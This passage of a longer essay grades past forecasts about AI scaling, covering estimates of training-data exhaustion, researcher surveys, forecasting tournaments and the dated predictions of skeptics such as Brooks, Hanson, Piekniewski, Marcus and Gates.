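Money can increase the supply of chips more easily than the supply of text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, October 2022) estimated when language models would use up the available text. It distinguished ordinary online writing from high-quality text, meaning material that had passed some filter, such as books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and well-received web pages.

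"Will we run out of data?", a 2022 paper, estimated that there were 9 trillion words of high-quality text, with a range of 4.6 trillion to 17 trillion. The largest training dataset already had about 2 trillion. Datasets were doubling about every 16 months, while the stock of text grew by 4% to 5% a year. On the middle figures alone, the largest dataset would need the whole stock in about three years. The paper's fuller calculation put the most likely date around the middle of 2024, and it concluded that high-quality text would probably run out before 2026. It forecast that ordinary text would last until some time between 2030 and 2050.

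Datasets grew roughly as predicted. Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. The 2022 estimate of all high-quality text equals 11 trillion tokens, at about 0.8 words per token. By that estimate, the text should already have run out, but in 2025 Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, including text extracted from PDF files and text generated by earlier models.

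The forecast had underestimated the stock of text. In June 2024 Epoch AI, where most of the team worked, published a revision that raised the estimate for two reasons. Carefully filtered web pages had proved at least as good for training models as books and papers, which multiplied the estimate by five. Developers had also learned that a model can train on the same text several times without much loss of quality, which multiplied it again by two to five. The revision estimated the stock at 300 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use it up between 2026 and 2032.

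The forecast for high-quality text therefore got the date wrong. But Villalobos and colleagues had listed several ways it might fail, including the discovery of better methods for extracting good text from poor sources, and they had said only that progress "might" slow.

Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on both versions, still saw a serious bottleneck, telling Fortune (2024) that developers who run into limits on data can no longer scale up their models efficiently. The revision is more optimistic about what would happen after the text ran out. Epoch AI calculated that training larger networks on the same text could bring gains equivalent to using up to 100 times more computation before leveling off, and expected new techniques to provide further gains by then.

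#### The supply in 2026

The text that a training run needs can be estimated from its computation. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. With the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run on D tokens has D/20 parameters and takes

C ≈ 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 D²

operations. For C = 10²⁶ this gives D ≈ 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the revised stock. Developers often use more text than that ratio suggests, because a smaller network is cheaper to run afterwards. Ten times as many tokens per parameter would raise D to about 58 trillion, still less than a fifth of the stock. Most Claude models of 2026 are below this level of computation, so they can hardly have exhausted the supply. Epoch AI had expected the limit to bind at about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, a size it thought developers would reach in 2028. The revised forecast can't be scored yet.

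A shortage of text should also slow the fall in pretraining loss, but the loss has been falling faster. In November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token used to rise by 2% a year and now rises by 17%.

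Raschka (2026) took the curve as confirmation of his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The curve is strong evidence against a plateau at OpenAI, but it covers only text from the company's own codebase. A developer can improve a model's predictions of such text by training on a larger share of code, which is also easier to generate and check automatically than most writing. Two weeks later, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's losses, which have also been falling, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

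### Altman on giant models

In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, its chief executive Sam Altman told an audience at MIT that he thought the era of "these giant models" was coming to an end. Meyer (2023), writing in Fortune, took this to mean that ever-bigger language models were not the future. People have since quoted the remark as an admission that scaling was over.

Altman had made a narrower claim, about the number of parameters, according to The Decoder. He compared the race for more parameters to the race for higher chip clock speeds in the 1990s and 2000s. Phone chips later became far more powerful than those processors, and hardly anyone now asks about their clock speed. Altman added that OpenAI would make its models better in other ways.

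OpenAI did build at least one more very large model, GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025 and described as its largest yet. But the model was slow and expensive, and less than five months later OpenAI withdrew it from its service for developers and recommended a cheaper model that did as well or better on many tasks. By then, most of the attention was on the reasoning models, which OpenAI had improved through post-training and longer chains of thought.

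Altman was therefore right about how models would improve. It is unclear whether the era of giant models has ended, because the leading companies no longer publish parameter counts, and Pachocki's curve plots loss against date rather than size or computation. Altman's comparison with clock speed still seems apt. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion parameters, nearly six times as many as GPT-3. But it uses only about 32 billion of them for each token, so it does less than a fifth of GPT-3's computation per token.

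## Surveys of researchers and forecasting contests

People remember Marcus, Chomsky and LeCun's predictions partly because they made such definite forecasts. Surveys show how many of their colleagues shared their doubts, and forecasting contests, in which people assign probabilities to outcomes, show how inaccurate informed opinion was.

### What language researchers believed in 2022

The best evidence on researchers' opinions is the NLP Community Metasurvey of May and June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT came out. NLP (natural language processing) is the study of how computers handle human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) analyzed the answers of 327 people who had each recently co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues. Respondents marked whether they agreed with each statement in a series, then guessed what share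 of the field would agree.

Only 17% of respondents agreed that, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. On average, respondents had guessed that 47% would agree, which was their largest error about each other's views on any question.

| Statement | Agreed | Status in December 2026 |
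|---|---|---|
| Scaling existing techniques will solve practically any important problem | 17% | Open until the end of the century |
| Some important problems will require explicit linguistic structure, such as syntax | 50% | No deadline |
| Some important problems will require strong biases designed by experts | 51% | No deadline |
| One of the five most-cited systems of 2030 will draw on linguistics or cognitive science | 61% | Open until 2030 |
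| NLP funding and jobs will fall by half from their peak within 10 years | 30% | Open until 2032 |
| The same within 30 years | 62% | Open until 2052 |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | An opinion about priorities, not a forecast |

(A bias here is an assumption built into a system before it sees any data, such as Chomsky's universal grammar.)

The 83% who rejected the first statement claimed only that scaling would be insufficient. A single important problem that resists scaling would make them right, so it would be wrong to count them as failed forecasters. It is also debatable whether the reasoning models that appeared two years later use what counted as "existing techniques" in 2022. Most respondents did not expect a plateau either, as 57% agreed that recent large models were significant steps toward artificial general intelligence (AGI).

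The evidence so far gives less support to the half who thought linguistic structure was necessary. Models now translate, summarize and answer questions without any built-in syntax or dictionary of word senses. But the statement refers to "some" important problems without naming any, so it can't be scored either. The answers about linguistics and cognitive science surprised Michael and colleagues, who pointed out that even the most-cited systems of 2022 took little more from cognitive science than rough notions of neurons, attention and tokens.

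The expected collapse in funding is easier to measure but harder to interpret. Only 7% agreed firmly that it would come within ten years, and Michael and colleagues suggested several reasons to expect it. Progress might stall, a few rich companies might take over the work, or NLP might merge with the rest of AI. Only the first concerns a limit to scaling. Spending has risen enormously since 2022, which makes the prediction look poor, though it also means funding could fall further.

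#### Who answered

The 327 respondents were roughly 5% of the approximately 6,300 people who met the survey's publication requirement. In a random sample of 327, the 17% figure would have a margin of error of only about four percentage points. The larger concern is that respondents chose whether to take part. Americans made up 58% of them, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association, while people from Asia and the Pacific made up 8%, compared with 26%. Some 37% of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter, and 73% worked in academia.

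These biases probably affected the measured support for scaling in different directions. Having too many Americans probably raised it, because Americans were about twice as likely as Europeans to think that a model trained only on text could understand language (61% against 31%), and people who thought so tended to favor scaling. Having many academics probably lowered it, because they were more likely than people in industry to think that private firms had too much influence, and people who thought so tended to share the complaint about scale. For a majority of the field to have believed in scaling, those who didn't answer would have to have been about three times as likely to believe in it as those who did.

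The public critics of scaling were closer to ordinary professional opinion than one would have guessed from the publicity about large models. Many researchers who doubted that scaling would be enough seem to have thought that about half their colleagues disagreed.

### Grading a probability

Agreeing with a statement commits nobody to a number, whereas someone who gives a probability can receive a grade. A common grade for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score,

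(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Early results for AI forecasting were fairly encouraging. From December 2018 to December 2019, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the AI Index, which tracks progress in the field, collected 2,700 predictions on questions relevant to AI researchers. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports an average Brier score of 0.146 on the questions whose answers were known by then. A forecaster who always gave a 62% probability to the outcome that occurred would get about the same score.

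There were reasons to doubt experts' forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, cites a long study in which political experts predicted events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. But it also notes that progress in many technologies is quite regular over long periods, which experts could use to make predictions. Some people consistently forecast better than others. A US intelligence research agency sponsored a tournament from 2011 to 2015 that identified such people by tracking their accuracy, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The best became known as superforecasters.

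### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley whose group had created the MATH benchmark, paid for a contest on how quickly models would improve. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best published score on four benchmarks for June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, and the payment rule rewarded forecasters for stating their honest probabilities.

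| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (pictures altered to fool a network) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The results for MATH and MMLU were both far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that many had considered a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. The forecasters underestimated models' abilities on these benchmarks but slightly overestimated their robustness to the altered pictures.

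Google published Minerva's score on MATH the day the question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the best published score at closing would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic.

In the same contest, Hypermind forecasters expected MATH scores to pass 50% only in 2025, a prediction that seemed surprisingly high to Steinhardt at the time. Models passed 50% three years earlier than predicted. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast by Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and an interest in AI, which gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% even by 2026.

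Eli Lifland, a participant, criticized the platform for limiting how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. He thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen within his 90% range without the limit. He expected that he would still have been badly wrong on MATH. Samotsvety had used different software without that limit, so the limit can't explain the whole error.

#### Would researchers have done worse?

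Steinhardt argued that the typical machine learning researcher would have been even further off than the Hypermind forecasts. His main evidence was his own reaction in 2021, when he wrote that the forecasts seemed to expect a lot of progress, even though he believed he expected more than most of his colleagues. He also recalled that at least one person had called the MATH benchmark pointless when it came out, because its problems were far beyond what models could do.

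This claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin, as Steinhardt partly acknowledged. Nobody had recorded researchers' predictions in advance, and one remark about a benchmark does not establish what the median researcher thought. He invited researchers who wanted to defend their reputations to register forecasts for the following year, and he registered his own on July 17, 2022.

The second round went better for the experts. By June 30, 2023, the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's forecast distributions. He had therefore slightly overestimated progress on MATH, although *The AI Risk Spectrum* counts this as another year in which forecasters underestimated progress. The Metaculus community did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH roughly right but again missed badly on MMLU. Their median forecast for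 MMLU in July 2022 was 72.5%, below the 74.2% that Steinhardt calculated would result from combining two models already published.

Steinhardt then revised his opinion of experts. He suggested that they had seemed so wrong in the first year because he was relying on hallway conversations, whereas in the second year they gave formal forecasts with some incentive to be right. Experts who register forecasts may also be better at forecasting than those who don't. If he was right about the incentives, they also matter for judging the skeptics, because most of the predictions people still quote come from interviews, essays and social media posts.

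### The persuasion tournament

The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them, and could earn rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

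*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts as participants, but a post by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) lists 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. One of them evidently has the numbers swapped. The later count is probably right, because the institute published it with its analysis of the results.

That analysis covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Four were about what AI models could do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probabilities the two groups had assigned to the actual outcomes.

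| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

An outcome with a probability of 9% should happen about one time in eleven, so one such surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting. Four are stronger evidence, but they weren't independent, because faster progress in language models would raise all four at once. If they had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' figures and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. It is fairer to say that both groups made one large mistake, and that the superforecasters made it more confidently.

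Some of the superforecasters' pessimism came from not knowing about recent results. In the first stage of the tournament, they gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. Minerva had reached 50.3% at about the time they submitted those forecasts. They raised their estimates considerably in later stages, and at least one cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

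The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so general pessimism about technology can't explain their low forecasts for AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions.

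#### Beaten by a straight line

Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the extended trend.

The simple methods' strong results cover the whole set of questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmarks don't fit either description. Assuming no change would have left the best MATH score at about 7%, and extending the trend in scores across model sizes had produced the estimate of 10³⁵ parameters. Forecasters who extrapolate still have to choose which trend to extend, and in AI that choice often affects the forecast more than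 the calculation does.

The correlation between participants' accuracy so far on the near-term questions and their estimates of risks later in the century was close to zero, so that accuracy did not show whose long-term views were right. Participants in the tournament also estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put it at 1% and experts at 9%, and the question is still open.

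### The AAAI survey of 2025

By 2025 models had far exceeded the expectations of 2022, but most researchers surveyed still doubted that scaling would lead all the way to AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, two thirds of them academics, for a report published that March (AAAI, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered all current approaches to AI, not only the language models mentioned in the article's title.

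The survey let people choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, for example, and 31% chose robots and other AI with a body. So the 76% may not represent even the 475 people who took part, let alone the field. It also can't be compared directly with the 83% who rejected the scaling claim in the 2022 survey, because that question was about solving practical problems in NLP. Still, neither survey suggests that most researchers had come to believe scaling would be enough.

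Respondents also estimated how much of a system would have to consist of symbolic techniques for it to reason at a human level, and 61.8% said at least half. These estimates are hard to check, because a share of a system could mean its code, its computation or its contribution to the results.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, disagreed with the majority. He had argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a reprint of a *Nature* article from November 2025, he called adding a hand-crafted symbolic element "probably a mistake".

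Researchers came to expect AGI sooner despite doubts about current methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median date in expert surveys moved from 2061 to 2047. Researchers can hold both views without contradiction if they expect somebody to find the missing methods, so a survey about scaling can't replace one about when AGI will arrive.

### How recent forecasts have fared

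Forecasts of benchmark scores have become more accurate since 2022, at least among people who follow AI closely. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest had 421 people predict the best scores at the end of that year. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the actual results.

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is an expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
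| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (finding security flaws) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Some of the starting levels were out of date. OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, had already reached 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. The survey's organizers added such figures only after some people had answered. Even so, the median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks. The largest miss, on Cybench, was 20 points, compared with nearly 38 points on MATH in 2022. Few of those who explained their Cybench forecasts had extended the existing trend, and many argued that the tasks looked hard or that companies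 would be reluctant to publish high scores.

Most of these forecasters had come through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, so they were not a cross-section of experts. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those who expected this later predicted the 2025 scores about equally well, so, as in the persuasion tournament, long-term views had little to do with near-term accuracy. The group was unusually optimistic about AI but still underestimated the companies' revenue by nearly half.

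AI models now forecast well themselves. ForecastBench, another Forecasting Research Institute project, compares their accuracy with that of superforecasters. The institute asked when AI would beat the superforecasters. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in 2026. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and estimates statistically how they would have done since, which becomes less reliable with time. All three dates could still prove right, because the question was when AI would beat superforecasters rather than match them, but the public's date now looks very late.

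## Dated public forecasts and bets by named skeptics

Hardly any prominent skeptics gave probabilities with their forecasts, so we can't calculate Brier scores for them. A few did set a date, bet money or list specific tasks, and one of them has publicly graded his own forecasts every January since 2019.

### Brooks and the next big thing

On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, published about forty forecasts on driverless cars, AI and spaceflight. He promised to review them every year until 2050. He predicted that each event would happen "by" a given year, "no earlier than" a given year, or not in his lifetime, which he defined as not before 2050.

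If nothing happens, a forecast that something will occur "by" a certain date fails, but a forecast that it will occur "no earlier than" that date succeeds. Brooks raised this issue in his scorecard for 2022, where he asked whether he deserved credit for two correct forecasts about things that nobody was trying to build.

Two of the forecasts concerned the end of deep learning's dominance. In one, Brooks predicted that in 2020 or earlier, "The popular press starts having stories that the era of Deep Learning is over." In January 2021 he counted this as met, citing a headline that *The Economist* ran in 2020, the year GPT-3 came out: "An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in." A strict reader would mark the forecast as missed, because an article about limitations doesn't say that an era is over. A lenient reader would point out that "starts having stories" is easy to satisfy,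 and that in 2018 Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* had already warned readers about an AI winter, a period in which funding and interest collapse. Under either reading, the forecast was about press coverage rather than deep learning's capabilities.

Brooks also forecast that a "generally agreed upon 'next big thing' in AI beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that papers about it already existed. In January 2024 he claimed he had been right, saying that the next big thing was large language models, which had arrived in 2023, and that the paper introducing the transformer dated from 2017. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) accepted this claim and described him as fighting hype "one successful prediction at a time".

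The phrase "beyond deep learning" is a problem for Brooks's forecast because language models are deep networks. Before the outcome was known, Brooks wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (2022) that the candidates so far, including transformers, all seemed to derive from deep learning, and that if that was all he got, he would "probably have to give" himself "a bad grade". In January 2025 he still described language models as layer upon layer of simple neurons.

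Brooks can defend his forecast with a clarification he made in 2018. When someone signing as Yann, apparently LeCun, commented that deep learning was not going away, Brooks agreed and explained that he meant only that the hype would move on to a new "poster child". He also considers neural networks to have been the next big thing three times already, so a fourth time would count. The forecast is correct on that reading, but it predicts almost nothing about technology, since any fashionable new kind of network would have satisfied it. On the literal reading, nothing has emerged yet, and he has until the end of 2027.

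In January 2021, Rodney Brooks wrote that GPT-3's rants would "not let it be part of any serious product", but ChatGPT, which he later named as the next big thing, is GPT-3's direct descendant. Two months after ChatGPT's launch, Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones on Crypto, Metaverse, Robots* (2023) quoted him as saying that people were again mistaking a new demo for a sign that everything had changed. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) answered "No and yes" to the question of whether he had foreseen language models.

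| Forecast of January 2018 | Date | Brooks's score | An outside score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press stories that the era of deep learning is over | By 2020 | Correct | Correct on a lenient reading |
| Investors want more than "X + Deep Learning" | No earlier than 2021 | Too pessimistic | Cannot be scored |
| A next big thing beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Correct | Open until the end of 2027 |
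| Conversational agent with long-term context | Demo no earlier than 2023, in use in 2025 | Too optimistic | About right |
| Demo of a robot that can get around almost any US home | No earlier than 2026 | Correct | Correct |

Brooks may be judging his forecast about a conversational agent too harshly. He says language models lack lasting memory, but OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory of earlier conversations in 2024 and extended it in 2025. Whether the forecast came true therefore depends on how much an agent must remember. For his forecast about investors, he had conceded in advance that there would be "no way to know when things change exactly".

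Brooks's forecasts about robots have done best. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he reported that nobody had demonstrated a robot that could cope with the steps and clutter of an ordinary home, and he closed two forecasts for 2028 early because he saw no real progress toward them. But these forecasts concern physical abilities and have little bearing on scaling. His 2018 statement that bears most directly on scaling had no date. He wrote that AI would consist of "point solutions", each good for one job, "for a long, long time to come". Within about five years, a single general-purpose model had made that wrong for anything a person can do in text.

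### Two forecasts of a bust

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that there was enough demand for deep learning. In December 2016, *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, compared deep learning to an innovation that improves only the very largest pipes. Such an innovation makes for spectacular demonstrations, but most of the value of pipes is in small ones. Deep learning needed plentiful data and skilled staff, and Hanson quoted a computer scientist who said that most firms "really just need linear regression on cleaned-up data".

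Hanson argued against a 2013 estimate that 47% of American jobs were at risk from computers, perhaps within a decade or two. Even if driverless vehicles replaced most drivers within a few decades, he said, that would be an ordinary rate of automation by historical standards. For this boom to be different, ten more jobs of that size would have to be automated in the same period. He concluded that deep learning could not "remake the world economy in two decades", and that the boom "must soon bust" to the extent that it rested on such hopes.

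Hanson's first forecast runs until December 2036. At the end of 2025, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was about 0.03% of the world economy, so he could still be right by a wide margin. His second forecast, that the boom would bust soon, had no deadline but has done badly, since ten years have passed without a bust. However, it applied only if the boom rested on hopes that half of all jobs would disappear, and investors may never have really believed that.

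Hanson's conclusion about the economy has held up better than his reasoning. He said that if a transformation were starting, we should see huge new revenue streams across many uses and a much larger rise in share prices, and both have since appeared. His comparison with pipes also failed, because a firm can use a language model without a data set or machine learning staff, so the technology turned out to suit small jobs very well.

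Hanson also took what he called an outside view. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thought this boom looked like the earlier ones and human-level AI was probably at least a century away. The earlier booms all ended, but people never agreed on what an ending would look like. In the LessWrong thread *another ai winter*, one commenter thought a company cutting a fifth of its staff to concentrate on research would be little evidence of an AI winter, and was probably not what "Robin" had in mind. Another replied that moving from applications back to research is exactly what happens in a winter.

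The AI researcher Filip Piekniewski made a more technical case in May 2018. In *AI winter is well on its way*, Piekniewski (2018) was "fairly positive" that an AI winter was coming, "perhaps sooner rather than later". Some of his evidence was weak. For example, he counted Andrew Ng's tweets, which had fallen from 0.80 a day in 2016 to 0.26 in 2018, and took this as a sign that a leading enthusiast had less to boast about.

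Piekniewski's argument about scaling was better. He wrote that networks had probably grown a thousandfold since AlexNet but were nowhere near a thousand times as capable. Unlike OpenAI, he took its chart of steeply rising training compute as evidence that more computation helped little without far more data, which only simulated games could supply. Image classifiers had stopped improving much after about ten times AlexNet's computation, and the projects at the top of the chart, such as AlphaGo Zero, only played games.

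He was right that more computation needs more data, as the Chinchilla results later showed. But his claim that deep learning does not scale failed because he was wrong to rule out another source for that data. OpenAI released its first GPT model two weeks after his post, and the web went on to supply trillions of words of text and hundreds of millions of captioned pictures.

Piekniewski's forecast of an AI winter is harder to score. He compared the winter to a stock market crash, which one can be sure is coming without knowing the date. A week later he added, in *ai winter addendum* (2018), that hype is a lagging indicator and that a winter becomes official only when nobody is left to buy, long after early funding has dried up. If so, continued enthusiasm isn't evidence against the forecast, however long it lasts. He also wrote that AI's earnings mattered only relative to what investors expected.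 By that test, the enormous spending of 2026 makes a later crash more plausible, and he could count even a crash in 2030 as confirming his forecast.

In the follow-up, Piekniewski predicted that each death caused by a self-driving car would halve the number of venture capitalists likely to invest in AI, so five deaths would leave one investor in 32. More than five people have since died in crashes of cars that were steering themselves, and venture investment in AI has grown many times over.

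In *AI winter*, Piekniewski (October 2018) reported nearly a quarter of a million views and suggested that such popularity was almost proof that something was going on behind the scenes. That popularity was good evidence that many people had doubts. Brooks ended his January 2024 scorecard by warning readers that another AI winter might come soon.

### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

Gary Marcus's "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", published in Nautilus on March 10, 2022, is probably the most quoted skeptical forecast of the period, though most people quote only its title. Taken literally, the title claims that deep learning is reaching a plateau. Marcus is more careful in the text, where he writes that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning" and are "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". No outcome could refute these statements, because they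 only raise a possibility.

Marcus offered three reasons. First, scaling laws are observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law arguably had. Second, they measure how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as comprehension. Third, recent models larger than GPT-3 had stopped improving on some measures, for which he cited DeepMind's paper on Gopher and a Google paper that found larger models more fluent but no more trustworthy. The first two points are fair. The third is only partly fair, because he listed truthfulness among the failures, and the largest model in the Gopher family was the most truthful.

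In the essay, Marcus proposed combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, and used spell checkers as an example. A program can learn from millions of users that "teh book" means "the book" without any spelling rules. But Google also corrects "cleopxjqco" to "Cleopatra", which almost no user is likely to have typed before, so it needs more than a record of past corrections. Marcus counted AlphaGo and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 as successful hybrids, and saw a symbolic program's win in the NetHack Challenge as a warning to the rest of the field.

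Marcus has published two report cards on the essay. The table compares them with the record.

| Claim in March 2022 | Marcus's own score | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| We "may" be running into scaling limits | Scaling helped but did not solve the problems (2024) | Cannot be scored; failed if "may" is dropped |
| Predicting words better is not comprehension | Still true (2024) | Cannot be scored |
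| Systems make stupid errors and state nonsense with authority | Still true (2024 and 2025) | Held, though errors are much rarer |
| We are nowhere near a household robot like Rosey in *The Jetsons* | Still true (2024) | Held |
| "Maybe, but maybe not" on Altman's programs that read legal documents and give medical advice | No reliable versions yet (2024) | Both in wide use; "reliable" has no agreed test |
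| Deep learning on its own struggles with arithmetic | Not graded | Failed |
| Hybrid systems are the best way forward | Vindicated (2025) | Depends on what counts as a hybrid |

The claim about arithmetic is the easiest to test, and it is missing from both report cards. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad without a calculator or any other tool.

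#### What the report cards grade

Critics judged Gary Marcus's March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" by its title. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Yann LeCun had all mocked it within two months. GPT-4 soon strengthened their case, and OpenAI was showing the model to Bill Gates by August 2022, five months after the essay was published.

Marcus answered that his critics had missed the point. In his 2024 report card, *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he accepted that progress had been immense but said that his earlier essay was about obstacles to general intelligence. He would change little apart from updating the examples and "slightly softening the title". This is a reasonable defense of the text, but it concedes most of the critics' case, since the title was the part they had attacked.

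Marcus has also summarized the essay in firmer terms than it used. In *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, published in November 2023, he listed six things the essay had argued, including that hallucinations (invented facts) "were not going away" and that large language models would not lead to artificial general intelligence. The essay had said that researchers had so far failed to stop models from producing falsehoods, and that hybrids "seem" the best way forward. Critics responding to the essay's title and Marcus relying on his memory of it were therefore both arguing about a bolder essay than the one he wrote.

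Marcus published the second report card, *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, in February 2025, after OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released reasoning models. He argued that the need for a new technique proved him right about pure scaling. This is his best point, and it fits the results on ARC and in planning, where larger models improved little until developers trained them to reason.

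He also counted DeepSeek's R1 as a step toward hybrids, because a rule-based program checked some of its answers during training. This is a very loose use of the word. A hand-written rule also compared AlexNet's guesses with the right labels, and nobody called AlexNet a hybrid. R1 uses no such rules when it answers a question. Models that write and run programs are much better examples of hybrids.

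Two of the remaining claims don't count in the essay's favor. One is that there had been only one giant leap since 2022, but Marcus says he was agnostic at the time about how many would follow. The other is that developers had caught up with one another and started a price war, which he says he did not spell out until late 2023. He admitted that when he wrote the essay, he had not foreseen how well OpenAI's research agent, Deep Research, might work. The last of the five claims, that models still invented facts and reasoned badly in places, was correct then and remains so.

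### Gates on GPT-5

In October 2023, Gates, who had recently called GPT-4 revolutionary, told the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* that there were many reasons to think GPT technology had reached a plateau. He did not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4, though he said he might be wrong. Marcus welcomed Gates and other converts that November. He thought Gates's remark was important because Gates had probably seen early versions of GPT-5.

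GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Gates had named GPT-4 as the comparison for his forecast, and GPT-5's time horizon on METR's tasks was about 34 times as long as GPT-4's, so the forecast failed. Marcus still called GPT-5 "underwhelming" when he reviewed his predictions for 2025, and many users agreed. They were comparing it with what they had hoped for, or with the reasoning models of the previous few months, so the complaint can't be scored in the same way.

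Gates's remark about a plateau is less clear, because "GPT technology" could mean pretraining alone or the whole line of products. If he meant pretraining alone, the remark looked right for two years, supported by the early withdrawal of GPT-4.5, until OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in 2026. That makes the slowdown a pause rather than a plateau, but Gates had given no date by which anyone could have distinguished the two.

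Altman, the other convert in that article, had told an audience in Cambridge that reaching general intelligence would take another breakthrough. Marcus took this as the sweetest vindication of all. But Altman had also said that language models could still improve a great deal and were far from their peak. He agreed that existing methods were insufficient but denied the plateau that Marcus had claimed in his title.

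### Five tasks for 2029

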